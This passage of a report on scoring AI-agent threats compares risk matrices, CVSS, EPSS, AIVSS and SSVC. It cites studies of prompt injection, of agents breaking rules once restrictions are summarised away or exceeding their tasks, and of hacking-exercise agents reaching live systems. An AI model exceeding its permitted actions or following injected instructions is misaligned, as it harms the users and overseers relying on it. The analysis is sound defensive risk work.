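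AI agents may well show the same pattern, because companies tend to require human approval for the most harmful actions. The junk replies and the $12 million payment compared earlier are an example. Removing the approver could weaken the pattern by making harmful actions more likely to succeed. Attackers can also weaken it by concentrating on the agents with access to the most money. So a matrix could rank threats reasonably well for an unsupervised agent but badly for the same agent under careful supervision.

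### The ceiling

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices. The most important for an autonomy table is that the highest category has no upper limit, so risks that differ enormously can get the same score. In the drilling matrix, a loss of $20 million gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

In a table with an autonomy axis, this ceiling can hide the effect of supervision. MAESTRO rates a threat with Critical impact and Possible likelihood as Critical. If a company removes the human approver and the likelihood rises to Likely, the rating is still Critical. A manager comparing the two columns would see no benefit from human approval for the threats where it could prevent the most harm.

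In the vehicle tables, two threats already have the maximum score, so their scores couldn't rise even if the manufacturer gave the agent more tools.

Adding a level above the current maximum would help for a while, and Krisper suggests that it can also counteract people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. But scores from before and after the change would not be comparable. The European Union had this problem with its energy labels. It added A+, A++ and A+++ above A as appliances improved, until regulators reset the scale to run from A to G. A company whose agents gain new abilities every few months might need to reset its scale much more often.

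Krisper also notes that a factor with the same value for every risk can't help rank them. Within one column of an autonomy table, the agent's autonomy is the same in every row, so adding it to each score doesn't separate the threats and can push several into the top band.

The opposite problem occurs near the borders between levels, where a small change in a rating can have large consequences. Krisper says moving a car part from ASIL D to ASIL C can halve the development effort. An assessor choosing between two exposure ratings therefore has a strong incentive to pick the lower one, especially when the definitions are as close as "a few times a year" and "once a month or more often".

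### How common these faults are

Thomas and colleagues searched an oil and gas database for papers on risk matrices and found 527. They excluded papers from before 2000, papers that didn't both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, and papers that repeated the same example, which left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the colours could rank a larger expected loss below a smaller one. For example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) would be yellow, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million) would be red.

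Five of the papers gave the worst level the lowest number, and the rest gave it the highest. Thomas and colleagues also moved the borders between levels in the drilling example. They set each border at a fixed multiple of the one before, starting with a multiple of 2 and increasing it to 3 or more. The ranking changed in three of the four versions.

The evidence that raters avoid extreme levels is weaker. In six papers with enough data, 83% of probability ratings and 52% of impact ratings were in the middle of the scale. But on a five-level scale, random choices would put 60% of ratings in the middle three levels, so the impact figure doesn't show much avoidance.

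The review covers only papers that promoted matrices in one industry, so it doesn't measure how often tables for AI agents have the same faults. But it does show that professionals can use a flawed method for years without its faults becoming obvious, even in a field where mistakes are very expensive.

### The case for simple scores

There is good evidence that crude arithmetic can be useful. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how well professors would rate 111 psychology graduate students. A prediction that gave equal weight to the students' test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for weights fitted to the data and tested on new cases, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement (based on the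 23 students for whom a comparison was possible).

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In another study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model combining the individual features they had recorded did. People seem to have similar difficulty with security risks. In *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, ten respondents rated information security risks, and their ratings didn't follow probability times severity, regardless of their expertise.

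This is a serious answer to the relabelling argument, because a sum can depend on arbitrary numbers and still predict harm better than a security team's overall impression. Equal weights are particularly attractive for AI agents because fitting weights takes a lot of data. Dawes says fitting requires 15 or 20 observed outcomes per factor, which would mean 150 to 200 for the ten AIVSS factors.

But the result depends on conditions that threat tables don't always meet. A higher value on each factor has to predict a worse outcome, whatever the values of the other factors. Autonomy doesn't meet this condition for the threat of swamping a reviewer, but AIVSS would still add points for it. Raters also have to judge each factor separately. If they start from an overall impression and choose ratings to match it, as may have happened with the vehicle tables, adding the ratings only reproduces that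 impression.

A correlation of 0.48 explains about 23% of the variation in outcomes, which leaves plenty of room for error. It would still help a team choose which 20 of 200 findings to investigate first, because a few mistakes wouldn't matter much. But it would be poor grounds for deciding that a particular agent can safely make payments without approval.

Addition has a firmer basis when each level covers a fixed multiple of the one below. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) describes logarithmic axes of this kind as a partial remedy. Suppose the four likelihood levels run from 0.01% to 100% a year and the four impact levels from $10,000 to $100 million, with each level ten times the one before. One more point on either rating then means roughly ten times the expected loss. The totals cover these ranges:

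| Total | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 5 | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| 6 | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 7 | $100,000 to $10 million |

Threats whose totals differ by two or more are always in the right order, provided the top level is not open-ended. Threats whose totals differ by one may be in the wrong order. Krisper describes the three scales in ISO 26262 as logarithmic, which makes adding them more defensible than adding the vehicle ratings, whose levels are undefined.

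Labels can also help people read such scales. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total in the UK, using imaginary flood risks. In the first, people answered questions comparing risks no better with an ordinary matrix than with a short text. They did slightly better than with the text when the matrix's cells grew larger towards the worst corner.

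In the second experiment, each level was five times as large as the one before, and all participants were told so. Those who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered 10.39 of 18 comparison questions correctly on average, compared with 7.61 for those who saw them labelled 1 to 5. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading numbers off the axis.

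Even with the better labels, participants got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The experiments also tested only whether people understood a matrix, not whether its ratings were right. Labels like these make sense only if the levels really increase fivefold, and if nobody knows the size of the steps, they would make a guess look like a measurement.

Both Krisper and Thomas et al. want organisations to replace risk matrices with quantitative methods, though Thomas et al. concede that a matrix may be better than doing nothing. Cox gives milder advice, which is to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them. For agent threats, cautious use seems reasonable if the table compares many similar threats at one autonomy level, defines its levels in numbers, and leaves possible catastrophes out of the ranking so that someone can examine them separately.

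### Comparisons that survive any labelling

Some comparisons don't depend on which numbers the team assigns to the levels. If one threat is at least as high as another on every rating and higher on at least one, it dominates the other. It will get the higher score with any positive numbers that keep the levels in order, whether the team adds or multiplies them, and with any positive weights.

The email table does well by this standard, since eight of the nine comparisons between two threats in the same column are cases of dominance. The exception is in the first column, where hidden instructions have a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, while swamping the reviewer has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2. Every change along a row is also a case of dominance, so as supervision decreases, hidden instructions and memory poisoning get worse and swamping the reviewer gets less serious, whatever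 numbers the table assigns to its ranked categories.

In the vehicle tables, memory poisoning dominates the threat of overwhelming the reviewer in five of the six settings and ties with it in the sixth. But among the junk replies, the leaked customer list and the diverted payment, none dominates another, so four reasonable rules could rank them in four different orders.

Dominance becomes rarer as a table gains ratings. If the ratings were random, one threat would dominate the other in about 66% of pairs with two four-level ratings, 30% with four such ratings, and 3.5% with the ten AIVSS factors. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the true percentages are probably higher. Even so, extra factors make it harder to rank threats without relying on arbitrary numbers.

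Dominance guarantees the right order only if one threat is rated higher on every scale or the two threats are actually equal wherever their ratings tie. Suppose two threats are both rated Possible, defined as a 1–10% chance, and one has High impact while the other has Medium. The High-impact threat dominates, but if it has a 1% chance of costing $1.5 million and the other has a 9% chance of costing $900,000, its expected loss is $15,000 and the other's is $81,000.

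That makes it most reliable within a single row, where the threat and the agent stay the same. For example, hidden instructions have the same likelihood rating with a daily log as with no review. These ratings match because of a fact about the system, so the increase in impact does make the threat worse.

Where neither threat dominates, more arithmetic on the same ratings won't establish which should rank higher. To rank the junk replies against the $12 million payment, the company has to estimate how often someone will attempt the payment, or decide how much routine waste it would tolerate to avoid one very large loss.

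## Whether scores match observed attacks and incidents

A table built on unsound arithmetic can still rank threats in roughly the right order, so its scores are worth comparing with actual attacks and incidents. If severity does rise with autonomy, attacks should succeed and accidents should happen more often, or both should do more harm, when people supervise less. If severity scores are to guide repairs, attackers should mostly use the highest-scoring flaws.

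### The argument that autonomy raises risk

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, then examined how moving up their five levels of autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks are present at every level because they come from the underlying language model, while others grow with autonomy. A chatbot's mistake is only a wrong answer, but an agent that chooses tools may choose the wrong one, and in an agent that works through many steps, one error can cause the next. For some values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For example, more autonomous agents can give people more help, but people may rely on them too much.

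The point about errors is easy to put into numbers. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nobody checks, the chance of at least one error is about 18% over 20 steps and 63% over 100. (This assumes independent errors that the agent never corrects.)

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, and that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They base this on reasoning rather than measurements. Agents at higher levels on their scale also usually have more tools and do more planning, regardless of supervision, so comparing levels doesn't isolate the effect of human control. Most of the experiments that seem to support the argument have the same problem.

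### Adding tools, memory and steps

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, gave harmful requests to a chatbot and to a web agent built on the same language model. The chatbot complied with none of them, and the web agent with 46.6%. On Mitchell and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale, the chatbot is near the bottom and the web agent is at the fourth level.

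The researchers then added and removed parts of the agent and found that three features weakened the model's refusals: putting the user's goal into the standing instructions that normally come from the developer, choosing actions one step at a time, and giving the model a running record of its actions and the pages it had seen.

None of these is about supervision. The person making the request was also the attacker, so an approval step would have asked the attacker for permission. The study is from February 2025, so its exact figure is dated, and the researchers suspected that models behave more recklessly on mock-up websites. The result is good evidence that turning a chatbot into an agent can weaken its safety training, but it has little to do with the columns of the email table.

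*ASEval* (2026), a more recent comparison, varied the tests instead of the agent. It tested agents based on eleven models. Tests that used only a single piece of text caused a security failure 22.9% of the time on average. This rose to 47.4% when tests also used the agent's tools, stored information and several rounds of interaction, though the individual failures were no more harmful.

This evidence supports raising the likelihood rating in a threat table when an agent gains tools or memory, but not automatically raising the impact rating. But a short test leaves little time for damage to build up, so it doesn't rule out a leak doing more harm when nobody reads the log.

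The best-controlled experiment has no attacker at all. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran five models through 1,800 simulated tasks in 16 kinds of work. Each task was legitimate and could be finished without breaking any rules. One task was sorting a mailbox, where the forbidden action was deleting messages. The researchers varied three things independently:

- whether the agent was under pressure, such as a deadline
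- whether it could still see the restrictions on what it was allowed to do
- whether the software made a forbidden action technically possible

Agents broke the rules in 55% of runs when a forbidden action was possible and they could no longer see the restrictions. Under the same conditions in ten other kinds of work, the rate was 62%, and restoring the restrictions reduced it to zero. No agent broke the rules when no forbidden action was possible.

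Restrictions can disappear in ordinary use because an agent's software often summarises a long history to save space. Ying and colleagues found no violations when the summary kept the restrictions, but an 87% violation rate when it left them out.

Human supervision didn't vary in this experiment, yet the violation rate ranged from 0% to 87%. That counts against treating autonomy as a direct cause of harm. If a company blocks the email assistant from deleting messages, that accident can't happen whether or not anyone is watching. Autonomy may still have an indirect effect, because an agent that runs longer without a person has more history to summarise and so more chances to lose a restriction.

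### Differences between models

The choice of model can matter as much as anything the company does to the agent. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden instructions people had planted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and replayed 43 of these attacks against five models. All 43 failed against four of the models. The fifth, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight (19%), one only partly. The tools were simulated and each model was tested only once per attack, so the rates for real agents could be higher or lower.

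According to the study, small, fast models are also the natural choice for agents that run automatically on every new message. So the least supervised agents may often use the models that are easiest to trick. Someone comparing incident rates across companies could easily blame autonomy for a difference caused by the model.

The *ASEval* results show a similar gap. The safest agent, based on GPT-5.4, failed 4.2% of the simple tests and 15.2% of the tests that used tools and memory. The higher rate was still below the average agent's failure rate on the simple tests.

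Models also differ in how far they go without being asked. *ANCHOR* (2026) scored coding agents from 0 to 100 on how much their actions exceeded the assigned task. Depending on the model, between 9% and 51% of runs scored above 60. One agent, when asked for a secure way to transfer money, built a cryptocurrency payment system instead of using an existing service. A column heading such as "nobody reviews individual actions" describes how much freedom the company allows, but not how much of it a particular model will use.

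### How people supervise agents

Usage data suggests that people supervise agents less as they gain experience, whereas the email table's columns assume that a company keeps to one level of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions.

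The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and it is some evidence that oversight continues without approval prompts. But most interruptions were for reasons such as supplying missing technical details or dealing with a slow agent, so they don't show that users would notice an attack.

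The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If the email assistant sent a message every ten seconds, it could send about four in a typical turn and 270 in one of the longest. An impact rating based on typical use would miss how many messages the assistant could send in the longest turns.

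At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Comparing accidents before and after such a period at such a company therefore could not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of less supervision.

Approval prompts may also provide less protection than their number suggests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them and that users experience approval fatigue. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a 93% acceptance rate could come from a careful user who rejects every harmful request and some harmless ones for ordinary reasons, or from a user who rejects 7% of requests at random.

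The careful user would stop every attack on the email assistant and the random user would stop only 7% of them, but their acceptance rates would look the same.

Asking users probably won't settle it either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of twelve people, found that participants could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but often didn't notice when they were doing it.

Agents sometimes restrict their own autonomy. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when a request is vague, but it may do little against hidden instructions, which can be unambiguous.

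### Where people allow autonomy

Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 actions by agents that its business customers had built. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for "risk". Risk here meant how much harm could follow if something went wrong, which is closer to impact. After grouping similar actions, Anthropic found few groups that scored high on both autonomy and risk. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4.

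People may give agents more freedom where mistakes do little harm, so this data doesn't establish that autonomy is safe. It reflects those choices and can't show what would happen if the medical agents ran unsupervised.

A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which included searching for unknown security flaws. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

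Claude made the autonomy and risk ratings, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Some actions that looked dangerous were probably tests, and some agents that seemed to run alone may have had a human reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't see.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies above makes the most important comparison for a threat-by-autonomy table, which is to run the same attacks against the same model with the same tools and change only the human reviewer.

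Attack tests usually don't include a human reviewer. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, assumes that nobody is supervising and acknowledges that a real user might see the malicious message and step in. Its results therefore apply to the right-hand column of the email table and don't show how much lower the scores in the other two columns should be.

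Other studies include people but measure something else. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) has almost the right design, with an agent that asks for approval before every message, only when it detects sensitive information, or never. But the study measured participants' privacy concerns and trust, not whether an attacker could get information out. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people complete tasks on manipulative websites, sometimes alone and sometimes while overseeing an agent. That comparison shows the effect of giving a person an agent, whereas a threat table needs the effect of adding human oversight to an agent.

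The gap may exist partly because the studies would have to be large. If a reviewer cut an attack's success rate from 10% to 5%, a study would need about 430 attacks with a reviewer and 430 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Most of the requests reviewers see would also have to be harmless, or the reviewers would soon start to expect attacks. If one request in 100 were hostile, they would have to judge about 43,000 requests.

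The evidence supports higher scores for agents with more tools, riskier permissions or weaker models. Removing a reviewer who catches harmful actions very likely raises risk, but the size of the increase is still a guess, so adding one point per column is not based on any measurement.

### Whether high scores predict exploitation

Far more data exists about ordinary software flaws than about AI agent threats. Each publicly listed flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and researchers can compare its CVSS score with what attackers later did.

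The usual alternative to CVSS is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes. EPSS uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and it updates the estimate daily. The estimate doesn't account for how much harm the attack would do.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, the company that develops EPSS, compares EPSS with CVSS on about 239,000 flaws. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher would mean fixing half of all flaws and catch three-quarters of those exploited in the following month. Attackers were using only about 6% of the flaws fixed this way. Choosing flaws by EPSS score could catch roughly the same share of exploited flaws with about an eighth as many fixes.

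Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, independently tested the scoring systems with a fixed workload. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. They then checked which of these flaws were added within the next 180 days to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The last column below shows how much better each system did than random selection, calculated as the share of exploited flaws caught divided by the share of flaws selected.

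| Test | Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security | CVSS of 7.0 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 times |
| Empirical Security | EPSS, set to catch about as many | 6% | About 75% | 12 times |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 flaws | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 5 of 40 | 2.5 times |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 flaws | Top 5% by EPSS | 5% | 16 of 40 | 8 times |
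| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 flaws | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 4 of 11 | 7 times |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 flaws | Top 5% by EPSS | 5% | 3 of 11 | 5 times |

CVSS scores contain some information about exploitation, but not much. EPSS was clearly better than CVSS for the 2025 flaws. The early 2026 result is based on only 11 exploited flaws, and breaking ties differently would have reversed it.

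Range compression causes those ties. In the 2025 test, scores alone determined only 241 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. The other 1,678 had to come from a group of 3,743 flaws that all scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled them by publication date. Even the best possible choice would have caught only nine exploited flaws. A team that used both lists would still have missed more than half of the exploited flaws in each period.

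AIVSS is likely to make such ties more common because it pushes scores closer together near the top. But the test used CVSS version 3, and AIVSS accepts only version 4.0, which may rank some flaws differently.

### Why another study favours CVSS

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It looked at 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 of which were in CISA's catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7. EPSS gave nine of the 13 less than a 10% chance of exploitation and had no score for three. The study then examined all 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% had ever had an EPSS score of 50% or more, and 22.4% had no EPSS score.

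The missing scores are a real weakness, because a team can't act on a prediction that doesn't exist yet. The 50% threshold is a less fair test. If 100 flaws are each accurately scored at a 10% chance of exploitation, about ten will be exploited even though none scored above 50%. A 10% chance is also high for a software flaw, since attackers never exploit most of them.

The CVSS result is also weaker evidence than it looks. More than half of the 600 flaws scored at least 7, so an exploited flaw would probably have scored high even if scores were unrelated to exploitation.

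The study compared four scoring systems and found that their agreement, after correcting for chance, was close to zero. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of every system. The systems disagree partly because they measure different things. A flaw that could do severe damage may not attract attackers, while a minor one may be easy to exploit on a large scale.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement using a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in substation equipment because criminals can't easily make money from them. Those scores may be accurate for the average substation, but they would have understated the risk to Ukraine's. An average could likewise understate the risk to a company whose email assistant handles unusually valuable information.

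Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the EPSS version released in June 2026 scores 0.633 on the company's accuracy measure, up from 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

However, AI could make exploitation harder for EPSS to predict. *FORGE* (2026) used AI agents to exploit known flaws automatically, at a cost of about $1.50 each, and they succeeded about as often on flaws with low EPSS scores as on flaws with high ones. A flaw with a low score therefore isn't necessarily hard to exploit. Attackers may simply not have bothered, and they may try more often when attempts are this cheap.

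### One flaw with two scores

CVE-2025-68613 is a flaw in n8n, a platform that companies use to build automated workflows and AI agents. Martinuz and Ceravolo traced its scores after it was published on 19 December 2025:

| Time after publication | CVSS score used in the test | EPSS probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.9, Critical, from a scorer other than NVD | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 8.8, High, from NVD | 63.8% |

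CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication.

The two CVSS scores are the ones version 3.1 assigns to a serious flaw that any logged-in user can exploit over a network. The choice between them depends on Scope, the metric on which the professionals surveyed by Wunder and colleagues disagreed.

The flaw ranked in the top 5% by CVSS with a score of 9.9, but not with NVD's score of 8.8. A team that relied on NVD's score could have decided, a few weeks before CISA's warning, to postpone the repair. The flaw was in the top 5% by EPSS both times, even with the early estimate of 3.5%.

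The flaw's listing in the catalogue shows only that somebody exploited it, not how much damage they did. CVSS rates severity, so the listing doesn't confirm that 9.9 was the correct score.

AIVSS would have removed most of the disagreement by raising both scores. With a factor sum of 6.5 and its default multipliers, 9.9 and 8.8 would become 10.0 and 9.6, both Critical. This is only an illustration, because the original scores use version 3.1. The flaw would have stayed in the urgent group, but that group would also have included nearly everything else.

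This was also one of the easier cases to check, because the flaw was in ordinary software. Many threats in an agent table never get a CVE number. Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes deleting branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Neither case involved a flaw to patch, because the agent had just done more than it was asked to. EPSS and CISA's catalogue don't cover such events, so the evidence on CVSS doesn't show how well a table rates them.

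### What incident records leave out

Records of exploited flaws are incomplete even for ordinary software. CISA's catalogue had 1,226 entries when *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* examined it, while EPSS's developers see attackers exploiting about 12,000 different flaws every month in data from network sensors and other sources. According to Hellsten and colleagues, the catalogue focuses on US federal systems, and requirements such as a vendor's acknowledgement or an available patch can keep dangerous flaws out of it. A flaw's listing date also isn't the date of the first attack. Martinuz and Ceravolo probably counted some exploited flaws as unexploited because they weren't on the list.

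Records of agent incidents are much sparser. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews two sets of incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. In one, an OpenAI test of a model's hacking ability reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic reported three cases in which models in hacking exercises got onto the public internet and into real organisations' systems. Siddik treats the factual details as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the incidents, and warns that neither record shows how often such incidents happen.

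The Anthropic cases also show that a careful rating can be wrong when it relies on an inaccurate description of the system. The models' instructions described the exercise as an offline simulation, but the environment, supplied by another company, had live internet access. An assessor relying on those instructions would have rated harm to outsiders as nearly impossible. The assessor could have found the error by testing the connection, but not by improving the scoring formula.

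Whether an incident becomes public depends on who notices it and whether they choose to report it. A company may keep an embarrassing leak secret unless the law or a customer forces it to disclose it. An AI developer that publishes its accidents can look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing. Popular uses also produce more reports. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, so coding agents could dominate a list of incidents without being unusually risky.

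Incidents are more likely to be noticed when people supervise an agent, which distorts comparisons between the autonomy levels in a severity table. Suppose a thousand unsupervised agents have 100 harmful incidents in a year, and their owners notice 20% of them. A thousand supervised agents have only 30, but their reviewers notice 80%. The records would show 20 incidents without supervision and 24 with it, so supervised agents would appear slightly more dangerous even though they had far fewer incidents.

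A company can avoid part of this problem with its own agents. It can log how many actions each agent takes under each level of supervision, including harmful ones that a reviewer stops, and later check a random sample of the unsupervised actions. If the email assistant sends 50,000 replies a year without approval, reading 500 of them would give a rough idea of how often ordinary mistakes get through. It would probably miss a single successful attack, because the sample would have only a 1% chance of including the reply with the stolen attachment.

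## Decision tables, combination rules and probability estimates

Nobody has measured how many points a missing reviewer should add to a severity score, but a security team can avoid using points by looking up an action in a table, forbidding certain combinations of abilities, or estimating losses in money. These approaches differ in how they handle instructions hidden in an outside message, both when a person approves every action the email assistant takes and when nobody reviews individual actions.

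### A table of actions

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a method for deciding how soon to fix a software flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions, and a table turns the answers into one of four actions:

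- Defer: do nothing for now.
- Scheduled: fix the flaw during normal maintenance.
- Out-of-Cycle: fix it sooner than that.
- Immediate: use all available resources, and pause normal operations if necessary.

CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating responses to software flaws, expects many organisations to resolve even deferred flaws within perhaps 90 days (*What is SSVC?*).

CERT/CC has drafted a table for AI agents in CERT/CC's *AIVSS*. Despite the name, it uses neither a CVSS score nor OWASP's formula. The assessor chooses one of three levels for each of these:

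- Exploitation: attackers are using the flaw (Active), a method is publicly known (Public), or neither (None).
- Agent level: a Copilot is heavily constrained and needs human oversight. A Specialist has significant autonomy within one domain. A Prime Mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.
- Systemic impact: the harm is negligible to the business (Contained), affects a major function (Significant), or threatens the whole organisation or public safety (Critical).

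Here are all 27 outcomes:

| Exploitation | Systemic impact | Copilot | Specialist | Prime Mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| None | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| None | Critical | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Public | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Public | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle |
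| Public | Critical | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Contained | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Significant | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Going from Copilot to Prime Mover makes the action one step more urgent in eight of the nine rows, and in the ninth it is already Immediate. Going from Copilot to Specialist changes the action in only three rows.

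The table is unfinished. The proposal to add it to SSVC dates from November 2025, its author relabelled it as work in progress in January 2026, and the introduction is still a placeholder.

### Judgements inside the table

In a decision table, a mild answer can offset a serious one, as it can when teams add up ratings. A points system can reproduce all 27 outcomes in the table. The levels of exploitation earn 0, 2 and 8 points, the agent levels 0, 2 and 5, and the impact levels 0, 2 and 6. A total of 0 means Defer, 2–5 means Scheduled, 6–10 means Out-of-Cycle and 11 or more means Immediate. Numbering the levels of every scale 1, 2, 3 would not reproduce all the outcomes. CERT/CC gives no reason for any of these trade-offs.

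Some of the table's entries are hard to defend. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a Prime Mover, the action is Immediate even when the impact is Contained. A company could therefore pause its operations over a flaw that, by definition, does it negligible harm. If CERT/CC expects powerful agents to do more damage than assessors foresee, the impact rating should be corrected instead. The agent's reach also counts twice, because the definition of a Prime Mover includes interacting with critical infrastructure.

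The biggest judgements go into setting the agent level. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends deriving it from further tables, once for the whole system rather than for each flaw. The level depends on twelve ratings with three possible values each, so a single table would need 531,441 rows. ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, the proposal on GitHub, avoids this by sorting the ratings into three groups: the agent's power to act, its environment and memory, and its predictability.

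Human approval mainly affects the power to act. Under CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power*, the email assistant is rated Capable with an approver and High Leverage without one. The rating rises because approval is counted twice, once in the autonomy rating and again in the planning rating, which also depends on whether a person has to approve the plan. If only the autonomy rating changed, the assistant would stay Capable.

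The assistant has memory, which rules out the lowest environment level. Connected seems the closest fit, and Uncertain is a reasonable rating for its predictability. These ratings make it a Specialist with or without an approver. Hidden instructions are a publicly known attack method, and a leak of confidential mail could have Significant impact, so the action is Out-of-Cycle in both cases.

CERT/CC also allows assessors to skip the extra tables and choose the agent level directly. The assistant with an approver then fits the description of a Copilot, and the action becomes Scheduled. Whether the approver affects the action therefore depends on which method the assessor uses.

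Changing an agent's power to act can move it by at most one level, so removing the approver can't by itself turn a Copilot into a Prime Mover. The agent's memory, surroundings or predictability must also differ. The eight rows that become more urgent therefore don't measure the value of human approval.

Ranking flaws by rules instead of arithmetic can also produce a bad order. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, another tool that combines AIVSS with SSVC, sorts flaws first by whether an assessor has confirmed that a risk factor is present, and then by CVSS severity. A Low flaw in an assessed system can therefore rank above a Critical flaw in an unassessed one.

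### When three abilities meet

Combination rules flag abilities that are dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. With all three, an agent can follow instructions in a stranger's message to send out private data, and removing any one of them stops the theft.

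Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not act autonomously. It needs human approval or another reliable check.

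Meta's main example is an email assistant. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. They could keep it away from real private data, which removes B, or let it send only to trusted recipients or only replies that a person has checked, which limits C. The assistant in the email table has all three properties, so it satisfies the rule only with an approver.

A sum of points can't represent this kind of danger. Write 1 if the assistant has a property and 0 if it doesn't. The rule treats the danger of data theft as

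$$D = A \times B \times C,$$

which is 1 only if all three properties are present. In a sum, each property adds the same amount whatever the others are. If the sum has to be zero for an agent with only one property, every property must be worth zero points, and so the total for all three is also zero.

A sum with a cut-off can work in simple cases. For example, each property could earn one point, and the company could block any agent with three. But if long-term memory also earns a point, the company would block an agent that has memory, private data and strangers' mail even if it can't send anything. Giving memory a smaller weight would fix that case.

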